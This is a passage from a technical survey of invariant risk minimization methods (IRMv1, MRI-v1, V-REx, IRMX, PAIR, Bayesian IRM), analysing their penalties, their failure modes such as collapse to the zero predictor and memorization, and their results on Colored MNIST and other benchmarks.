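| IRMv1, plain penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 23% | 0.69 | 52% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 66% | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1, plain penalty | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 63% | 0.40 | 86% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 65% | 0.29 | 90% |

With the plain penalty, IRMv1 ended at the zero predictor on every dataset. Its risks were 1.00 in the regression and 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) in classification, the same as for an output of zero. On the original Colored MNIST, the outputs must have been tiny rather than exactly zero, because accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in testing, which implies that the sign still followed the colour in most runs. MRI-v1 never collapsed to zero, since the zero predictor has no special status under its constraint.

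With the augmented Lagrangian, IRMv1 no longer collapsed, but it still used the unstable feature. Its regression risks of 0.23 and 0.62 lie between those of the linear mixed predictor and those of the flexible predictor that detects when the angles coincide. MRI-v1 almost exactly matched the oracle's risk, so its network did not exploit the corresponding loophole. That network was a single convolutional layer followed by averaging and a linear layer, and a larger one might behave differently.

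Much of this does not show up in accuracy. On the second version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 scored 91% and MRI-v1 90%, but their test risks were 0.47 and 0.29. As in the two-bit model, every predictor that weights the stable bit more heavily makes the same decisions. Accuracies did differ in the shape-and-texture classification task, where the labels come from continuous angles. IRMv1 scored 77% there, while MRI-v1 and the oracle both scored 86%.

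The description of the second version does not fit its results. Huh and Baidya state that the digit matches the label with probability 0.9, which would limit any classifier that ignores colour to 90% accuracy. Their oracle reached 94%, which suggests label noise of about 5%. Under logistic loss, the two-bit mixed predictor exists at 5% noise but not at 10%, because it requires noise below about 8.3%. At 5% noise, the mixed predictor's test log loss is 0.52 and the invariant predictor's is 0.20. IRMv1's result is much closer to the mixed predictor's loss, and MRI-v1's is closer to the invariant predictor's.

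Neither condition helped much on photographs. Huh and Baidya took two classes each from VLCS and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife pictures from camera traps. On VLCS, MRI-v1 had a test risk of 0.64, against 0.92 for ERM, but its accuracy was four points lower than ERM's. On Terra Incognita, its accuracy was 36%, against 39% for ERM. They attribute this to the environments sharing too few similar inputs for IRM or MRI to work well.

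### Equal risk

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from the risks themselves. If a predictor does better in one training environment than in another, a larger shift in the same direction should widen the difference. They penalize the variance of the training risks, a method they call V-REx:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R_e(f)+\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R_e(f)\big).$$

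At κ = 0 this objective is ERM, and as κ grows it approaches a hard constraint of equal risk across environments. Meeting the constraint may require making the predictor worse in its best environment, which is intended.

In the two-bit model, the hard constraint always selects the invariant predictor. The risk of a fixed predictor is a straight-line function of β, like the derivative in the scalar constraint, so if it is equal at two values of β, it is the same at every β. This includes β = 1/2, where the unstable bit carries no information about the label. The invariant predictor has the lowest possible risk at β = 1/2, and its risk is the same at every β, so no predictor with equal training risks can have a lower risk. The argument holds for squared and logistic loss and for predictors of any form. It also covers the angle regression, where the environment with uninformative texture is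 the test environment.

Equal risk and equal mean of fY are closely related. For a predictor that satisfies the scalar constraint under squared loss, the formula for the risk in the two-bit model extends to labels of any size:

$$R_e(f)=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]-\mathbb{E}_e[fY]\big).$$

If the mean of Y² is the same in every environment (for labels centred on zero, this means constant label variance), the risks are equal exactly when the means of fY are equal. This closes the loophole in MRI-v1. The flexible predictor with 0.70, 0.86 and 0.48 has equal means of fY but violates the scalar constraint, with derivatives of −0.036 and +0.036 in the two training environments. A predictor that satisfies both conditions has equal risks, so the straight-line argument applies.

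In the main two-bit example, the invariant predictor has a better V-REx objective than the mixed predictor once κ exceeds about 610, and a better one than the ERM predictor once κ exceeds about 1,600. The V-REx solution's reliance on the unstable bit then shrinks as 1/κ but doesn't reach zero at any finite κ. Raising κ still moves this solution towards the invariant predictor, whereas raising λ moves the IRMv1 solution towards the mixed one.

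Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx and IRM performed about equally well on the original Colored MNIST, with test accuracies of 68.7% and 66.9%, using hyperparameters that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned on the test set. V-REx did better than IRM on variants in which the mix of digits, classes or shades also changed between environments. When they chose hyperparameters using validation data from the training environments, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52% on Colored MNIST, averaged over its three environments. The methods also had nearly equal scores on three datasets of ordinary images.

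### Equal risk added to IRMv1

Chen and colleagues combine the IRMv1 penalty with the variance of the risks across environments, and call the result IRMX. When the only objectives are the risk and the IRMv1 penalty, the mixed predictor keeps the invariant one off the Pareto front. Adding the variance as a third objective puts the invariant predictor back on the front, because its variance is zero while the mixed predictor's is positive.

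They prove that in the two-bit model, under either loss, the only predictors that change sign when their inputs do and satisfy both the scalar constraint and equal risk are the invariant ones. Without the sign condition there are other solutions, such as 0.8·X₁ scaled down slightly with a suitable constant added. Under squared loss these all have a higher risk than 0.8·X₁, so the combination still selects the same predictor.

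Minimizing a fixed weighted sum of three objectives can still miss points on the Pareto front, so Chen and colleagues also propose PAIR (Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization), an optimizer that adjusts the weights at every step. The user sets a preference for each objective, typically 1 for the risk, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance. PAIR first trains on the risk alone, then moves towards a solution where the objectives are in the chosen proportion.

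Their test accuracies on Colored MNIST separate the contributions. The modified version uses the probabilities of the main two-bit example.

| Method | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMX, fixed weights | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 86.5% |

Most of the improvement on the modified version comes from V-REx alone. Adding the IRMv1 penalty with fixed weights lowers accuracy slightly on both versions. PAIR recovers that loss and ends slightly above V-REx alone, but the two differ by about a standard deviation or less.

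An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a reason to keep IRMv1. When they moved the second training environment of the original benchmark closer to the first, V-REx's accuracy fell more sharply than IRMv1's. They explain that the gradient of the variance of the risks vanishes as the environments converge, while the IRMv1 penalty still provides a signal.

The squared-loss calculation does not support that explanation. Near the invariant predictor of the original benchmark, with a gap g between the two values of b, V-REx leaves a weight of about 3.7/(κg²) on the unstable bit and IRMv1 leaves about 4.2/(λg²), so the two penalties weaken at the same rate as the gap shrinks. When the gap closes, the remaining part of the IRMv1 penalty constrains only the scale of the outputs. Chen and colleagues also mention that variance estimates from small batches are noisy. The calculation leaves this noise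 out, and it seems the likelier cause.

In another demonstration, the label was sin(X₁) + 1, and X₂ was irrelevant but differed between two training regions. The predictions of IRMv1 and V-REx varied with X₂, while PAIR almost removed this dependence. But the labels contain no noise, so any function that fits the training points exactly has zero risk, zero penalty and zero variance. None of the three objectives can distinguish the right function from the others, so PAIR's success must come from how it reaches a solution.

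On six realistic datasets from WILDS, the combination, IRMX, did better than either part alone. Among nine methods, the average rank was 2.2 for PAIR, 4.0 for IRMX, 4.5 for ERM, 7.0 for V-REx and 7.7 for IRMv1. In one of these datasets, RxRx1, the task is to identify the genetic treatment applied to cells in microscope images. IRMv1 scored 8.2% on it, V-REx 7.5%, IRMX 28.7% and ERM 29.9%, so the combination avoided the very low scores of its two parts but did not improve on ordinary training.

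### When the labels are noisier in one environment

The assumption of constant label variance fails in the first example Arjovsky and colleagues gave for IRM. X₁ is Gaussian with variance σ². The label is X₁ plus independent noise, also of variance σ². X₂ is the label plus noise of variance 1. The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

X₁ causes the label and X₂ is an effect of it. Regressing the label on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing on both inputs gives X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which changes with σ². Other environments may replace X₂ with anything, such as a constant of a million, so f = X₁ is the only linear predictor whose risk stays bounded in all of them.

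Write f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. The derivative in the scalar constraint is

$$\sigma^2\big(w_1^2+2w_1w_2+2w_2^2-w_1-2w_2\big)+w_2^2.$$

The IRMv1 penalty can be zero for two values of σ² only if w₂ = 0 and w₁ is 0 or 1, which leaves the zero predictor and X₁. The scalar constraint therefore works here, and no linear predictor corresponds to the mixed predictor.

The mean of fY is σ²(w₁ + 2w₂), which is equal in the two environments only if w₁ = −2w₂. The best predictor that satisfies this condition has w₁ = w₂ = 0, so MRI-v1 selects the zero predictor.

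Equal risk does worse still. Half the squared error has the mean

$$R_e(f)=\tfrac12\sigma^2\big[(w_1+w_2-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2\big]+\tfrac12 w_2^2.$$

The risk is equal at two values of σ² only if the bracket is zero, which requires w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0. So the only linear predictor with equal risk in both environments is X₂.

| Condition | Linear predictor selected | Risk, σ² = 10 | Risk, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
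| None (ERM) | 0.06·X₁ + 0.94·X₂ | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Scalar constraint | X₁ | 5 | 10 |
| Equal mean of fY | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Equal risk | X₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right predictor's risk is twice as large in the second environment because the label there is twice as noisy. V-REx does not distinguish that noise from an error the predictor could correct. IRMX adds the scalar constraint to equal risk, but this does not help, since X₂ fails the scalar constraint and no linear predictor satisfies both.

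Krueger and colleagues give this analysis for a general version of the model. Requiring equal risk recovers the cause if only the noise in X₂ varies, but recovers the predictor that uses the effect if only the noise in the label varies. Their theorems on when this requirement identifies the causes of the label therefore assume that the label's mechanism is the same in every environment and that its noise is the same for every input.

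Their experimental results are consistent with this. When the noise in the unstable inputs varied, the squared errors of the learned weights were below 0.01 for both IRM and V-REx. When the label noise varied, V-REx's error on the unstable weights reached 19 in one setting, where IRM's was 0.10.

They also tried subtracting the label variance from each environment's risk, which did not help. Example 1 suggests why. Without halving, the risk of X₁ is σ² and the label variance is 2σ², so the difference is −σ², which still changes between environments. The correction would have to subtract only the variance that no input explains, which nobody knows in advance.

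### Two invariant predictors

Requiring equal risk can also select the right predictor when the exact objective selects the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct environments in which the exact constraint admits two useful predictors, and the one with the lower training risk has the higher worst-case risk. The two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each equal −1, 0 or +1. X₁ takes each value with probability 1/3 in every environment. X₂ is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of the other values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3.

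The labels are ±1. In every environment, the mean label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone, so f₁ = 0.3·X₁ and f₂ = 0.3·X₂ are both invariant. The mean label given both inputs varies across environments, and Kamath and colleagues prove that for almost every choice of two or more environments, an invariant predictor can depend on at most one input.

With half the squared error as the loss, the risk of f₁ is 0.47 everywhere and that of f₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, X₂ is rarely zero there, so f₂ has the lower risk and the exact objective selects it. As θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero and uninformative, and the risk of f₂ rises to 0.50, that of the zero predictor. The differences in risk are small, but this failure involves no relaxation. The training environments identify the invariant predictors correctly, and the exact objective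 then picks the wrong one.

Adding equal risk to the exact constraint would select f₁, because the risk of f₂ varies with θ. Requiring equal mean of fY would also select f₁. A changing risk correctly indicates a problem with the predictor in this example but wrongly indicates one in Example 1. The risk changes here because an informative input becomes rarer, whereas in Example 1 it changes because the label becomes noisier. One cannot tell from the training risks alone which case applies.

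Kamath and colleagues consider a stronger requirement, that the joint distribution of the label and the representation be the same in every environment. It would also select f₁, but no representation can satisfy it when the distribution of the label changes. In Example 1 the variance of the label is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, so even a constant representation would fail.

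## Small outputs and the zero predictor

The IRMv1 penalty is the squared rate at which the risk changes when one factor multiplies all the outputs. Such a factor hardly changes outputs that are close to zero, so shrinking any predictor's outputs can lower its penalty. The zero predictor has zero penalty on any data. The risk term counteracts this shrinking, but whether it prevents it depends on the units of the outputs, where training starts and how much data there is.

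### Units of the output

Three changes of scale leave the prediction problem essentially the same but change how heavily λ counts.

| Change | Risk | Squared derivative | λ now acts like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation times γ, free classifier divided by γ | same | times γ² | λγ² |
| Classifier fixed at c instead of 1, same predictions | same | divided by c² | λ/c² |
| Labels and outputs times k, squared loss | times k² | times k⁴ | λk² |

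The first change is possible only while the classifier w is still free. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is the average of φ times the loss's slope at w·φ. Multiplying φ by γ and dividing w by γ leaves w·φ and the slope unchanged, so the derivative is multiplied by γ. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that letting γ go to zero therefore shrinks the penalty to zero without changing the risk. On the original Colored MNIST probabilities, a γ of 0.01 would leave every output of the ERM predictor unchanged but raise the λ at which the invariant predictor overtakes it from about 87 to about 870,000.

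Their remedy is to fix the classifier. The classifier can undo any invertible map applied to the representation, so it can be fixed at any nonzero value, conventionally 1, and the representation can adjust to compensate. With a value of c, the predictor is f = cφ. The derivative is then 1/c times, and the penalty 1/c² times, what it would be for the same f with a classifier of 1. The same predictors therefore have zero penalty for every c, but a λ of 100 with the classifier fixed at 0.1 has the same effect as a λ of 10,000 with the classifier fixed at 1. If the classifier is a fixed vector of weights, its squared length replaces c², provided the representation spreads f over its components in the way that minimizes the penalty.

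Under squared loss, the strength of the penalty depends on the units of the label. The derivative is an average of f(f − Y), which is quadratic in those units, and the penalty squares it. Predicting house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars therefore makes the same λ a million times stronger relative to the risk. Scale also matters within a single dataset. If labels and outputs are twice as large in one environment as in another, that environment counts four times as much in the risk and sixteen times as much in the penalty. Logistic loss avoids this problem because its outputs are log-odds, which have a fixed unit.

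Recoding the labels from ±1 to 0 and 1 halves them and shifts them. The halving divides the effective λ by four for predictors that treat the two labels alike. The shift changes what an output of zero means. If 0 stands for a camel and 1 for a cow, the zero predictor classifies every picture as a camel with complete confidence, and its penalty is still zero.

### The reply that the risk term discards it

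The zero predictor satisfies the scalar constraint because the penalty multiplies each conditional error by the output, which is 0. If the mean label is nonzero, the zero predictor is not invariant, since adding a constant would lower the risk.

The zero predictor can satisfy the scalar constraint when a more accurate constant does not. Suppose the mean label is 0.4 in one environment and 0.6 in another. A constant output of 0.5 has conditional errors of +0.1 and −0.1 and a squared derivative of 0.0025 in each environment. The zero predictor has larger conditional errors, −0.4 and −0.6, but no penalty.

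Arjovsky and colleagues' reply, that the risk term would discard the zero predictor, can be made precise under squared loss. A predictor that satisfies the scalar constraint has equal averages of fY and f², so its risk is

$$R_e(f)=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]-\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]\big).$$

The zero predictor therefore has the highest risk of all predictors that satisfy the constraint. The scalar-constrained objective selects it only when no other predictor satisfies the constraint.

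If the model is too simple, the zero predictor can be the only one with zero IRMv1 penalty. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues let the label be X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance e that differs between environments. The only linear predictor with zero penalty is then the zero predictor, although X determines the label completely. Adding a constant doesn't help, because for f = wX + b the derivative in the penalty is e(w² − b) + b², which is zero at two values of e only if w and b are both zero. With variances of 1 and 2, the zero predictor has a total risk of 7.5, against 5.25 for a constant output of 1.5. One speaker in the dialogue suggests using cross-validation to lower λ in such cases, which moves the objective back towards ERM.

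### Where training stops

Even when a better predictor satisfies the constraint, gradient descent may not reach it. Take the stable bit alone, with a = 0.8, and let f = s·X₁. In each environment the IRMv1 objective is

$$\tfrac12(s^2-1.6s+1)+\lambda(s^2-0.8s)^2.$$

The squared derivative (s² − 0.8s)² is zero at s = 0 and at s = 0.8, the invariant predictor. Between them it rises to 0.0256 at s = 0.4. The slope of the objective factors into

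$$(s-0.8)\,\big[1+2\lambda s(2s-0.8)\big].$$

The bracket has no roots when λ is below 6.25 (in general, 4/a²), so the invariant predictor, s = 0.8, is then the only minimum. Above that value, a second minimum appears close to zero. At λ = 10,000 it lies at s ≈ 0.00006, and a barrier about 256 high separates it from the invariant predictor. The risk is 0.50 at the minimum near zero and 0.18 at the invariant predictor, so the reply is right that the invariant predictor is lower. But every run that starts below s ≈ 0.4 still ends near zero, because it would have to cross the barrier to reach the invariant predictor.

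With logistic loss and a = 0.9, the squared derivative peaks at an output of about 1.08, or a probability of 75%. At λ = 10,000, the penalty at this peak is about 480. A network whose initial outputs are small starts between zero and the peak, where the penalty pushes the outputs toward zero.

This explains why implementations begin with a small λ. Kamath and colleagues used λ = 1 for the first phase of training. The second minimum doesn't exist at that value, so the outputs reach roughly their ERM size in this phase. With the original Colored MNIST probabilities, the larger penalty applied later then helps, because the squared derivatives fall steadily along the curve of correctly scaled predictors from the ERM weights of 0.291 and 0.598 to 0.5·X₁. In the main two-bit example, the same procedure leads to the mixed predictor instead. The sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues has no first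 phase, but it starts every weight at 1.

The barrier exists partly because the predictor has only one weight. Adding a constant gives f = w₀ + w₁X₁, and the derivative becomes w₀² + w₁² − 0.8w₁, which is zero on a circle through both the zero predictor and the invariant one. Halfway round one side, the predictor outputs 0.8 when X₁ is +1, which is correct, and 0 when X₁ is −1, which is wrong but adds nothing to the derivative. The risk falls along the circle from the zero predictor to the invariant one, so the point near zero is now a saddle, and a training run can leave it without the objective increasing.

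More generally, the zero predictor stops being a trap under squared loss when some combination of features is uncorrelated with the label in every training environment. Such a combination always exists if there are more features than environments. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the same geometry for linear predictors. Each environment defines an ellipsoid through the origin, and the ellipsoids intersect in several connected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. They conclude that the problem stays sensitive to initialization.

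Leaving the saddle is slow, however. At λ = 10,000 the objective curves upwards about 12,800 times as sharply in the direction of w₁ as downwards in the direction of w₀. Plain gradient descent needs a step size below about 0.00016 to stay stable, and at that step size w₀ takes close to 40,000 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.4. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the steps for each weight, so this step count doesn't apply to them directly. Still, slow escape plausibly explains why the networks that Huh and Baidya trained with a plain penalty ended with near-zero outputs.

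### Sampling noise

The calculations so far use exact distributions. In a finite sample, the error rate of the stable feature is never exactly the same in two environments, and this can make the zero predictor the true minimum of the IRMv1 objective.

In the example of Kamath and colleagues, small shifts to three environments lead to the zero predictor. The shifted environments have (α, β) equal to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). The best multiple of the stable bit is 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third, so no single nonzero multiple satisfies all three constraints. Even among general functions of the two bits, which can also include a weight on the unstable bit, a constant and a product term, only the zero predictor satisfies them.

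Exact invariance fails in the same way. The mean label given X₁ differs between the environments, so only representations that carry no information about the label remain. With real samples, the number of cows and camels would also differ slightly between environments, and then no predictor would be exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues expect this for almost any finite dataset. The scalar constraint, however, always has a solution, since the zero predictor satisfies it on any data.

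The shifts are small, so the invariant predictor almost passes. The predictor closest to passing is about 0.48·X₁ − 0.03·X₂, and its squared derivatives sum to 0.000035. Its total risk is about 0.33 lower than the zero predictor's, so the zero predictor has the lower objective only when λ exceeds roughly 9,600.

This threshold grows in proportion to the number of examples. A shift of 0.005 in an error rate of 0.25 is one standard error for about 7,500 examples. For f = a·X₁ and n examples per environment, the sampling noise in each derivative has variance a²(1 − a²)/n, and the risk is a²/2 below that of the zero predictor. The two effects balance at

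$$\lambda\approx\frac{n}{2(1-a^2)}.$$

With a = 0.5 and n = 7,500 this gives 5,000, about half the threshold in the shifted example. The threshold there is higher partly because the third environment's error rate is off by only 0.001, which alone raises the threshold for 0.5·X₁ to about 7,300. Adjusting the weights on both bits raises it the rest of the way. Kamath and colleagues suggest raising λ at a suitable rate as n grows. In this model any rate slower than n works, because the penalty term due to noise at the invariant predictor then vanishes while the constraint still tightens. On a fixed dataset, letting λ go to infinity gives the zero predictor.

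The original code estimates the penalty by multiplying the derivatives from two halves of a batch. This removes the average contribution of this noise but not the variation from one dataset to the next, which is also of order 1/n.

The point near 0.48·X₁ − 0.03·X₂ remains a local minimum of the penalty, so a run that starts with outputs about as large as ERM's can stay there at any λ, even though the zero predictor has a lower objective. In that case, a large λ is usable only because the optimizer does not reach the global minimum.

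The number of environments also matters. With only the first two shifted environments, there are two equations for two weights, and a nonzero solution still exists near 0.40·X₁ − 0.08·X₂. Noise that shifts the error rates by only 0.005 reduces the weight on the stable bit from 0.50 to 0.40 and gives the unstable bit a negative weight.

Kamath and colleagues propose relaxing the exact constraint instead, so that a classifier qualifies if its risk in each environment is within some ε of the best classifier's on the same representation. In the shifted example, the risk of 0.5·X₁ exceeds that of the best function of X₁ by at most 0.00005, while the gap for the best use of X₂ alone is up to 0.02, so a suitable ε separates them. The relaxation brings back the search over all classifiers that IRMv1 was designed to avoid, and Kamath and colleagues leave open how to implement it.

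### When a network begins to use a feature

A network that starts with small weights begins close to the zero predictor, so the shape of the penalty near that predictor affects which features the network learns first. Wang and colleagues study this with Landau theory, a method from physics that describes a phase transition by expanding the energy in low powers of a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition. Here the quantity is the network's weight on a feature, and the energy is the training objective.

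Their simplest model has one feature X and two layers with weights w and θ, so the prediction is wθX. Write β for the product wθ, c_e for the average of XY in environment e, and q_e for the average of X². The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is −c_eβ + q_eβ². Averaged over environments, the penalty is

$$\lambda\big[\overline{c_e^2}\,\beta^2-2\,\overline{c_eq_e}\,\beta^3+\overline{q_e^2}\,\beta^4\big],$$

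where the bars denote averages over environments. Since β is a product of two weights, these are the fourth-, sixth- and eighth-order terms mentioned earlier, and there is no second-order term.

Whether a feature starts to grow from small weights depends only on the second-order terms. The risk contributes −c̄wθ, where c̄ is the average of c_e, and weight decay contributes ½μ(w² + θ²). When w and θ are equal, these terms sum to (μ − c̄)w², so the weights of a positively correlated feature grow if c̄ exceeds μ and shrink back to zero otherwise.

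The IRMv1 penalty doesn't appear in this condition, so no value of λ changes which features the network starts to use. These features also start growing at the same rate as under ERM, c̄ − μ. With the original Colored MNIST probabilities, c̄ is 0.7 for colour and 0.5 for the digit, so colour grows faster.

A penalty with a second-order term moves the threshold. If it adds ½λγw², where γ measures how sensitive the feature is to the environment, the condition becomes c̄² > μ(μ + λγ). With c̄ = 0.7, μ = 0.2 and γ = 1, the feature never starts to grow once λ exceeds 2.25, while a stable feature with γ = 0 is unaffected. Wang and colleagues checked these thresholds by starting gradient descent very close to zero and measuring the early growth rate. Growth began at a signal strength within 0.000005 of the calculated value. Penalties without a second-order term barely moved the threshold.

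IRMv1 limits a feature only after it has begun to grow. If one keeps just the fourth-order term, growth stops at about

$$\beta\approx\frac{\bar c-\mu}{\bar q+2\lambda\,\overline{c_e^2}},$$

with q̄ the average of q_e. For a stable bit with c_e = 0.8, no weight decay and λ = 10,000, this gives 0.00006, which is the minimum near zero from the one-weight example. The coefficient is the mean of the squared correlations. For a feature on its own it is just as large when the correlation is the same everywhere as when it varies, so at this stage the penalty suppresses a stable feature as readily as an unstable one.

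The penalty on variation appears only at larger weights. For colour alone on the original benchmark, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty divided by λ is 0.5β² − 1.4β³ + β⁴. It rises to about 0.016, then falls to a second low point of 0.0048 near β = 0.69, close to the weight ERM would choose. For a stable feature the second low point would be exactly zero, so a network that already relies on colour is penalised only 0.0048λ for its instability. When λ passes about 50, this penalty outweighs the reduction in risk, and the best weight on colour drops from 0.69 to about 0.01. Wang and colleagues predict such abrupt drops for IRMv1 at large λ and attribute them to the negative sixth-order term.

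The V-REx penalty, which is the variance of the risks, also starts at fourth order if the zero predictor has the same risk in every environment. But its leading coefficient is the variance of c_e across environments, which is zero for a stable feature.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues on handwritten digits shows the contrast. The stable feature was the digit's group, with 25% label noise, and the unstable one was a bright patch in the corner of the image. The patch's correlation with the label ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 over four training environments and was −0.70 in testing. In training, the correlation's mean square is 0.49 and its variance is 0.0009, so the leading coefficient for IRMv1 is more than 500 times the one for V-REx. Every network trained from scratch for 2,000 steps with the penalty at full strength throughout.

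The four environments contained identical digit images, and only the patches differed. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. At λ = 30,000, V-REx reduced the network's response to the patch to 0.6% of its ERM level. It kept an AUC of 0.974 for recognizing the digit's group, against 0.977 for ERM, and raised the test AUC from 0.215 to 0.735. IRMv1 damaged digit recognition earlier along its range of λ.

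The expansion predicts this damage for networks trained with a large λ while their outputs are still small. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the runs starting with a small λ, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the penalty's shape at larger weights.

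## Models that fit every training example

The IRMv1 penalty is zero for the zero predictor because rescaling an output of zero changes nothing. The penalty is also nearly zero for a classifier that gets every training label right by a wide margin, whatever features it uses. The classifier's loss is already so low that rescaling its outputs cannot reduce the loss much.

### How the derivative fades

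Under logistic loss, the loss on an example depends only on its margin m = Y·f(X), which is positive when the sign of the output matches the label. With an output multiplier w the loss is log(1 + e^(−wm)), and its derivative at w = 1 is −m/(1 + e^m). Averaging over an environment gives

$$\left.\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot f)\right|_{w=1}=-\,\mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}\right].$$

The table shows the values when every example has the same margin.

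| Margin | Log loss | Size of derivative | Squared derivative | Penalty at λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.072 | 723 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.034 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

The derivative is largest at a margin of about 1.28 and then falls almost exponentially. The fit has to be complete, though, because an example with a margin of −5 contributes +4.97, about as much as 150 examples with a margin of 5 contribute in the other direction.

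The mixed predictor satisfies the scalar constraint because errors of opposite sign cancel. When a model fits every training example, no cancellation is needed, because each example contributes only a tiny amount, always of the same sign. The penalties in IRMv1 variants that square each example's derivative before averaging therefore vanish too. The V-REx penalty also vanishes, because all the training risks approach zero together.

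If a classifier separates the training labels, scaling up its outputs drives both the risk and the penalty toward zero for any λ. When colour and shape each separate the labels, a classifier using either one can approach the lower bound of the IRMv1 objective, so the optimizer determines which one the model learns. Suppose the colour input is ±1 and the shape input is ±0.01. A margin of 10 requires a weight of 10 on colour but 1,000 on shape, so gradient descent starting from small weights reaches the colour solution first.

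With squared loss the penalty is exactly zero, since f(f − Y) is zero on every example where f equals Y.

A large network can fit every training label by memorizing the labels, including the wrong ones. A perfect fit can also be the right answer, if the stable feature determines the label.

### Memorized labels

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that any model with zero training loss solves IRMv1, and that it solves the exact objective too if one checks the constraint on the training sample. The proof is short. Risk is never negative, so a classifier with zero risk in every environment is optimal in every environment. (Logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so for that loss the result holds only in the limit of large margins.)

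Suppose a network trained on Colored MNIST, with its original probabilities, outputs the correct ±1 label for every training image and predicts from colour on any image it has not seen. On the training sample, the mean label given an output of +1 is 1 in both environments, so every conditional error is zero. On new images from the same two environments, the mean label given that output is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, and in the test environment it is −0.8. The exact constraint therefore holds on the sample but fails in the population. The problem here comes from checking the constraint on the training sample, not from the linear restriction.

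The IRMv1 penalty can be computed on held-out images instead, but it may then favour the wrong network. The held-out squared derivatives sum to 0.20 for the network above, which falls back on colour. They sum to 0.50 for a network that memorizes in the same way but falls back on the digit, because outputs of ±1 are even more overconfident for a feature that is right only 75% of the time. If each network's outputs are first rescaled to fit the pooled held-out data, the sum is zero for the digit and still positive for colour, which is the right order.

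*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a linear version. The label is a weighted sum of stable inputs plus noise, the unstable inputs are noisy copies of the label, and many further inputs are pure noise. If there are more inputs than training examples, a linear model can fit every label exactly and reach an IRMv1 loss of zero. If the unstable and noise inputs alone outnumber the examples, a model that ignores every stable input can also reach zero. This holds however the environments differ, so more varied environments do not help unless they also bring enough examples.

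Replacing the penalty may not help either. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) consider inputs with far more dimensions than examples. The label shifts the input along a stable direction and an unstable one, where the strength θ of the shift changes between environments. They prove that for some signal strengths, with 99% probability, any rule that separates the training data with a positive margin has a worst-case error of at least one half. In the same setting, a two-stage algorithm that does not have to separate the data achieves arbitrarily low error.

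An invariant classifier that separates the sample exists in this setting, but no rule can pick it out from the data. In so many dimensions, the part of a classifier that matters is a weighted sum of the training examples. Separating noisy examples requires spreading weight over many of them, and their unstable components add up. Once the classifier responds more to the unstable direction than to the stable one, reversing θ makes it wrong at least half the time. When the two environments contribute equally many examples, the theorem holds only if the stable signal is sufficiently weak compared with the unstable one, so it does not apply to every large model.

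### Experiments with large networks and small samples

Lin and colleagues first trained ordinary ERM networks on Colored MNIST and measured the V-REx penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use colour, then fell to zero as they memorized the labels. At that point the predictions for 60% to 70% of the test images still depended on colour. The penalty vanished sooner with wider networks and smaller samples. When they then trained with the IRMv1 or V-REx penalty, it also decayed to zero, while 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on colour.

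They then varied the number of training images. The table gives test accuracies for a network with 390 hidden units per layer. Bayesian IRM is their own method.

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| V-REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
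| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |

IRMv1 falls almost to the level of ERM, while the oracle loses only eight points. In these data, a classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of training images, and one that uses only the digit is right on 75%. With 10,000 images and no weight decay, IRMv1 exceeded both by memorizing training images, reaching 95% accuracy in training but 22% in testing. Weight decay of 0.01, ten times the usual amount, lowered training accuracy to 65% and raised test accuracy to 50%. Another tenfold increase left both at about 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

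Memorization can't be the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression with only four inputs, where the test error of IRMv1 rose from 2.15 with 5,000 examples to 13.75 with 500. A linear model with four weights cannot memorize 500 noisy labels. Sampling noise in the derivatives is the more likely cause there, and it must also contribute to the losses on Colored MNIST.

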